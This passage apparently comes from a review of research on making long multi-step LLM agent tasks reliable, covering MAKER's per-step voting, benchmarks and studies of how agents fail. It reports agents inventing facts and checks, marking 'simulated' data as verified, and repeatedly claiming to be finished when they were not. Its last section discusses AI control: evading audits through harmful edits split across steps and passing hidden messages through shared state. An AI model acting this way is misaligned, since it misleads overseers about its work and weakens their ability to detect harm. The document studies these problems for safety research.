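Comparing the reasons behind the answers has worked better. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that merges several written solutions into a tree that branches where they first disagree. Another model then compares the next few lines of each branch and picks the better-supported one. On questions where the majority was wrong and a minority was right, the method recovered the right answer 65% of the time for school mathematics and 82% of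 the time for a set of competition problems.

Over all questions, the gain was much smaller, averaging about three percentage points across four benchmarks. Yang and colleagues used small models and did not test long chains of steps. At a hard step in such a chain, a 65% chance of recovery would still leave a 35% chance of losing the run. Their method also needs at least one voter to disagree, so it cannot help with a unanimous mistake. A check on the state itself, such as counting the checkers, doesn't depend on disagreement. If a program can recognise a right answer, a model that finds it only 20% of the time has about a 99% chance of producing it at least once in twenty attempts.

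## Can the method handle tasks whose steps are not known in advance?

MAKER solved the twenty-disk puzzle under conditions that few practical tasks offer. Meyerson and colleagues could rely on four things:

- a procedure whose two rules determine every move
- fixed boundaries between steps, since each step is one disk move
- a short and complete state, made up of three lists of disks and the previous move
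- one right answer to each step, which software can match exactly

They also knew the right answers in advance, which let them work out the required lead in votes before the run.

Changing a large program is a very different kind of task. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, gave AI agents 77 long tasks to do by typing commands. In one, the agent must update an application built on LangChain, a library for programs that use language models, after a change to the library broke the application's code.

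| What the Hanoi run had | What updating a program involves |
|---|---|
| A procedure | The agent knows the goal, but has to find out which code no longer works and how to replace it |
| Fixed boundaries between steps | A step could be a changed line, a rewritten function or a test run, and nobody knows how many the task will take |
| A short, complete state | An edit may depend on any file, on the library's documentation or on the results of earlier tests |
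| One right answer per step | Many different edits can work, and some cause trouble only after later edits |

The last difference can make voting choose a wrong answer even when the model is usually right. Suppose 90% of a model's replies contain a working edit, split equally among ten versions, and the other 10% all contain the same faulty edit. If replies count as the same answer only when they match exactly, each working version gets 9% of the votes and the faulty edit wins with 10%.

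The size of the state causes a separate problem. If the software leaves an important file out of the prompt, every vote lacks that information, so asking again won't help.

One advantage of programs is that an agent can run them and see what breaks. At least one of the 15 models that Li and colleagues tested completed the LangChain update in one long session, without a vote on each step.

Meyerson and colleagues leave open how many important problems people or models can divide into small enough steps. Some problems may have no such division, and finding one for others may take too much computation.

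### Letting agents propose the steps

In an appendix to the MAKER paper, Meyerson and colleagues describe a system that has to find its own steps. They gave it pairs of large numbers to multiply. Every agent was a call to gpt-4.1-mini, with a prompt for its particular role. The system solves a problem as follows:

1. It asks for 2k − 1 proposals for splitting the problem. Each proposal contains two smaller problems and a rule for combining their answers.
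2. Other calls vote on the proposals until one has k votes. If none gets that many, the proposal with the most votes wins.
3. The system treats each of the two smaller problems in the same way, splitting them further.
4. It stops splitting when the winning proposal offers no further split or when it reaches a depth limit. It then asks for 2k − 1 direct answers and takes a vote on them.
5. When both smaller problems have answers, it asks for 2k − 1 combined answers and takes another vote.

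For example, a proposal might split 48,213 × 60,507 into 48,213 × 60,000 and 48,213 × 507, with the rule "add the results". The two products are 2,892,780,000 and 24,443,991, which add up to 2,917,223,991.

Separate calls read the candidates and choose one, so two good proposals can be worded differently and the system doesn't need the exact matching used in the Hanoi run.

With a depth limit of five, accuracy rose with k, reaching 100% for pairs of five-digit numbers and 95% for pairs of six-digit numbers. The researchers also plot single-call accuracy for each size, but they do not state those figures or the number of problems tested in the text, so it is hard to judge how much the system improved on a single call.

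The comparison also favours the system because the system makes many more calls. If every branch is split five times, one multiplication involves 31 splits, 32 direct answers and 31 combinations. With k = 3, each of these 94 decisions requires five candidates and at least three votes, for a total of at least 750 calls. A fairer baseline would use the same number of calls to vote on complete answers.

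The experiment goes beyond Towers of Hanoi because nobody told the system where to divide the problem. But gpt-4.1-mini's training data almost certainly included long multiplication, so the model may only have had to reproduce a familiar method. Any valid split also leads to the same product, and work on one half never affects the other, whereas in a large program, renaming a function in one file can break code in another.

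Splitting the problem also creates a new way to fail. If a bad split wins the vote at the top, the final answer will be wrong even if every later vote is right.

Meyerson and colleagues call these results preliminary. They say a general version would have to handle an unknown number of steps, steps of varying difficulty, and mistakes in judging whether two proposals mean the same thing.

### Did the curriculum-trained system find its own steps?

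In December 2025, two researchers at the technology company Wipro criticised MAKER for assuming that someone already knows where each step begins and ends. In *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving For Robust Long Horizon Tasks*, they describe a Towers of Hanoi system with 4,096 agents on a 64-by-64 grid. A curriculum first activates the agents near the centre and adds those further out as the active ones improve.

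This system also works from a plan. The solution has 31 moves, the fewest possible for five disks. Before the run, the software assigns each move, in order, to a place on the grid, with early moves near the centre and later ones towards the edge, so the agents don't have to work out which move comes next.

It is unclear whether the agents have to solve the puzzle. Each agent uses a small Mistral model to check whether the agent's position on the grid is consistent with its assigned task. The sample prompt, "pixel:10,50,cat:2", mentions no disks or pegs. If the agent's record and the model's confidence are too weak, a larger DeepSeek model does the check instead. The system counts a move as complete when enough agents near the move's assigned place have succeeded.

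The training raises an agent's competence score after a success and teaches a separate algorithm which part of the grid to activate, but it leaves both models unchanged. The researchers compare how quickly three such algorithms get through the curriculum, but they do not report how often the system solves the puzzle. They also mention a preliminary 40% to 70% reduction in samples with no loss of correctness, but don't include that comparison in their results. The criticism of MAKER is fair, but the experiment doesn't show that this system can find the steps itself.

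### Why not use a program?

An ordinary program can solve Towers of Hanoi or multiply two numbers almost instantly. The puzzle is still a good test of a model's reliability, as Meyerson and colleagues reply, but that doesn't justify using three million model calls on a real task that a program could do.

*Beyond State Machines* (Garigipati, Ayan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on the procedure for assigning an internet address to a device on a mobile network. In three versions, the model called a separate tool for each step and found the procedure in its standing instructions, a database or the request itself, depending on the version. In the fourth, it called a single tool containing an ordinary program that carried out the whole procedure.

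The test device already had a reserved address, so the step-by-step versions needed only three calls: authorise the device, look up the address and record it. The researchers ran four Qwen models 50 times on each version. A run counted as correct only if the model made exactly the right calls in the right order.

The single tool produced the most correct runs, the fewest errors and the shortest delays. Most of its errors came from the smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, which sometimes called the tool more than once. The three larger models usually succeeded with the step-by-step versions too, so for tasks of this length the single tool mainly helped the smallest model.

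The models were less reliable on longer procedures. In a second test, the researchers gave the three larger models 100 network-monitoring tools and asked them to call between 5 and 50 of them in a set order, with 30 runs at each length. The 9-billion- and 35-billion-parameter models got much worse by 20 calls. Qwen3-Coder-Next, which the researchers chose for its skill with tools, was almost perfect up to 30 calls but much less reliable at 50. Most failed runs stopped too early.

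Garigipati and colleagues did not test the single-tool version at these lengths, but a program that makes 50 calls in a fixed order doesn't lose its place or stop early by misjudging whether it has finished. It can still contain a bug, but engineers can test it once and reuse it, whereas a model may make a new mistake on any run.

### When does a step need a model?

Garigipati and colleagues give two reasons for including a model in the system. First, scripts need a separate rule for each condition they might meet, and they can fail when the network is in an unexpected state. Second, an operator may need a procedure that nobody has programmed yet.

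A sensible division is to let a program do everything that people can specify in advance, including running fixed sequences, updating the state and checking answers. The model then does only what no available program can, such as working out what a customer's complaint is about or choosing how to respond to an unfamiliar error.

Having a program do most of the steps can make a large difference. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps and a model gets 1% of them wrong at random. If the model does every step, its chance of making no mistake is about 0.004%. If a program does 950 of the steps without error and the model does the other 50, the chance rises to 61%. Voting on each of those 50 until one answer leads by two votes would raise it to 99.5%.

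That last figure is optimistic, because the steps left for the model will often be the hardest and may have several acceptable answers.

### Where do errors enter realistic tasks?

Studies of failed agents suggest that the most damaging mistakes often come early. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected runs by seven models on programming and other command-line tasks, and annotated 1,794 of them by hand, covering more than 63,000 steps. Failures usually began within the first few steps and often stayed hidden until the agent could no longer recover. Most came from what the researchers call epistemic errors, which concern what the agent knows or believes.

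Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, most of them answering research questions. In the 88 runs that came from one public collection, the error that led to failure typically occurred 18% of the way through. Of all 95 errors, 40 were bad decisions by agents that had the information they needed. In another 25, agents made something up, such as a fact none of them had looked up or a check none of them had done.

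In 13 runs, the error occurred before the work had properly begun. In 10 of these, a managing agent gave its team a garbled version of the task or a different task.

The 18% figure doesn't prove that early steps are more error-prone. Wang and colleagues looked for the earliest error that contributed to each failure. If a run contained three or four contributing errors at random points, the earliest would typically come about that early. They recorded a second independent error in only 34 of the 95 runs, so multiple errors probably explain only part of the pattern. Agents that get stuck after a mistake also lengthen the run, so the mistake appears earlier as a share of it.

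Claude, an AI model, annotated the records, and the researchers have not yet checked how well it agrees with human annotators on them. In 59% of the 88 runs, Claude placed the error's origin within one step of an existing human label. The human labels marked the decisive mistake, which is not always the earliest one, so perfect agreement should not be expected.

### How far do checks on each step reach?

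Wang and colleagues also judged which safeguards could have detected and acted on each error. More than one safeguard could apply to the same run.

| Safeguard | Share of failed runs it could have reached |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads evidence the agents ignored | 74% |
| A record of the task's goals and limits, fixed at the start | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the environment before acting | 43% |
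| A rule for stopping runs that have stalled | 40% |
| A record of where each stored fact came from | 38% |
| Automated tests | 21% |

These are judgements about past runs. Nobody ran the agents again with the safeguards in place, so the actual benefits could be smaller.

The judge ranks highest because evidence of the error was usually available. In 68 of the 95 runs, something contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs, an agent had the evidence in its input and never mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. One agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

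The list does not include MAKER's voting, which would probably miss many of these errors. If a manager has given the voters the wrong task, they can all agree on a good answer to it. Voting might catch some invented facts, since separate calls may invent different ones, but nobody has tested that on these runs.

An agent can also pass the checks on most parts of a long task and still fail the whole. The first version of Li and colleagues' benchmark, *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), graded agents on subtasks and combined the results into a score from 0 to 1. Of 782 runs, 50 reached the pass mark of 0.95, and another 90 scored between 0.75 and 0.95.

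### Can agents undo their mistakes?

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) argues that agents fail on long tasks because they rarely catch or reverse early mistakes, not because they make more mistakes than on short tasks. On this view, finding the first error matters more than lowering the average error rate. However, the analysis attributes each failure to one decisive step, which simplifies failures with several causes.

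The runs studied by Wang and colleagues support part of this argument. Agents or tools detected a problem in 29 of the 95 runs. There was some response in 34 runs, usually another attempt or a new plan, but none completely removed the error. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the error, so it later got stuck again.

The researchers judged that restoring a saved copy of the agent's state from just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In another 56, the problem was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, and they expected the agent to repeat it. They may have been too pessimistic about some of the bad plans, because a model can produce a different plan when asked again.

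Restoring the agent also does not undo its effects on the outside world. No action in the 95 runs changed a shared or outside system, so the runs cannot be used to estimate how often such damage occurs.

Results on the newer benchmark are less bleak. Li and colleagues let each agent work for up to three hours and scored its result every 30 minutes. The average score rose from 0.29 after half an hour to 0.43 at the end. Only 65 of more than 1,100 runs finished more than 0.05 below their score at 30 or 60 minutes, and most of these were in games and puzzles, where a later move can spoil a good position. Most unsuccessful runs therefore failed to finish the work rather than losing earlier progress.

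The two results are compatible because they measure different things. An agent can raise its score by improving many parts of a program while still misunderstanding one requirement and leaving the original error in place.

Success was still uncommon. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, reached a score of 0.95 on 37 of the 77 tasks, and across all 15 models, 16.8% of runs reached that score. Astra reached it on 24 of the 30 tasks that involved reproducing a program's behaviour from examples, but on only 13 of the other 47. Being able to check results against worked examples may partly explain the difference, though the two groups of tasks also differ in subject and design.

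Agents were also poor at recognising when they had finished. When an agent said it was done, the software checked the result and made it continue if the check failed. Runs that never passed produced 92% of these claims, partly because a failing agent could repeat the claim many times. Astra made it an average of 24 times on each task it failed. Without the outside check, an agent would have stopped at its first false claim.

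Voting on complete runs would be an expensive remedy. Li and colleagues estimate that Astra cost about $397 per task, before any discount for repeated input, so three attempts would cost nearly $1,200. Software would also almost never find matching votes to count, because two long programming sessions would rarely produce identical results.

### Would narrow steps make AI systems safer?

Meyerson and colleagues argue that dividing work into very small steps could make AI systems easier to control. A model that handles one narrow step needs little information and can affect little else, so people can restrict and audit it more easily. Separate calls also have less opportunity to pursue a harmful goal together. If small models can do most of the work, fewer tasks will need powerful models, which may be more dangerous. They add that smaller models and narrower tasks might reduce the chance of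 creating AI systems that suffer.

The Hanoi run supports only one part of this argument, by showing that a relatively small model can carry out a long procedure when someone supplies the steps. It does not test the claims about control, because the model had no tools and could only return a move and three lists of disks. Nobody tried to make the model cause harm, or tested whether people could find bad behaviour more easily in many small steps than in one long run.

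Small steps would make auditing easier in some ways. When the rules require disk 1 to move, an auditor can see at once that moving disk 2 is wrong. But the run needed more than three million replies. At one second per reply, a person would need about 110 eight-hour days to read them, so most of the auditing would have to be automatic.

Some harms are also invisible in a single step. Several edits to a program can each look reasonable but together disable a security check, and someone has to examine the whole plan to notice. In a system like the one for multiplication, the calls that divide up the task would need particular attention because they decide what all the other calls work on.

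Separating the calls does not fully prevent coordinated behaviour either. Calls to the same model share the same training, so they could make the same harmful choice without communicating, just as they can repeat the same mistake on a hard step. In a practical task, they could also pass messages through the state, since a written summary of a programming project, for example, would have much more room for messages than MAKER's three lists of disks.

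A direct test would be to give the same task, with a hidden harmful goal, to a single agent and to a system that splits it into narrow steps, then compare how often auditors detect the goal and how often each carries it out.
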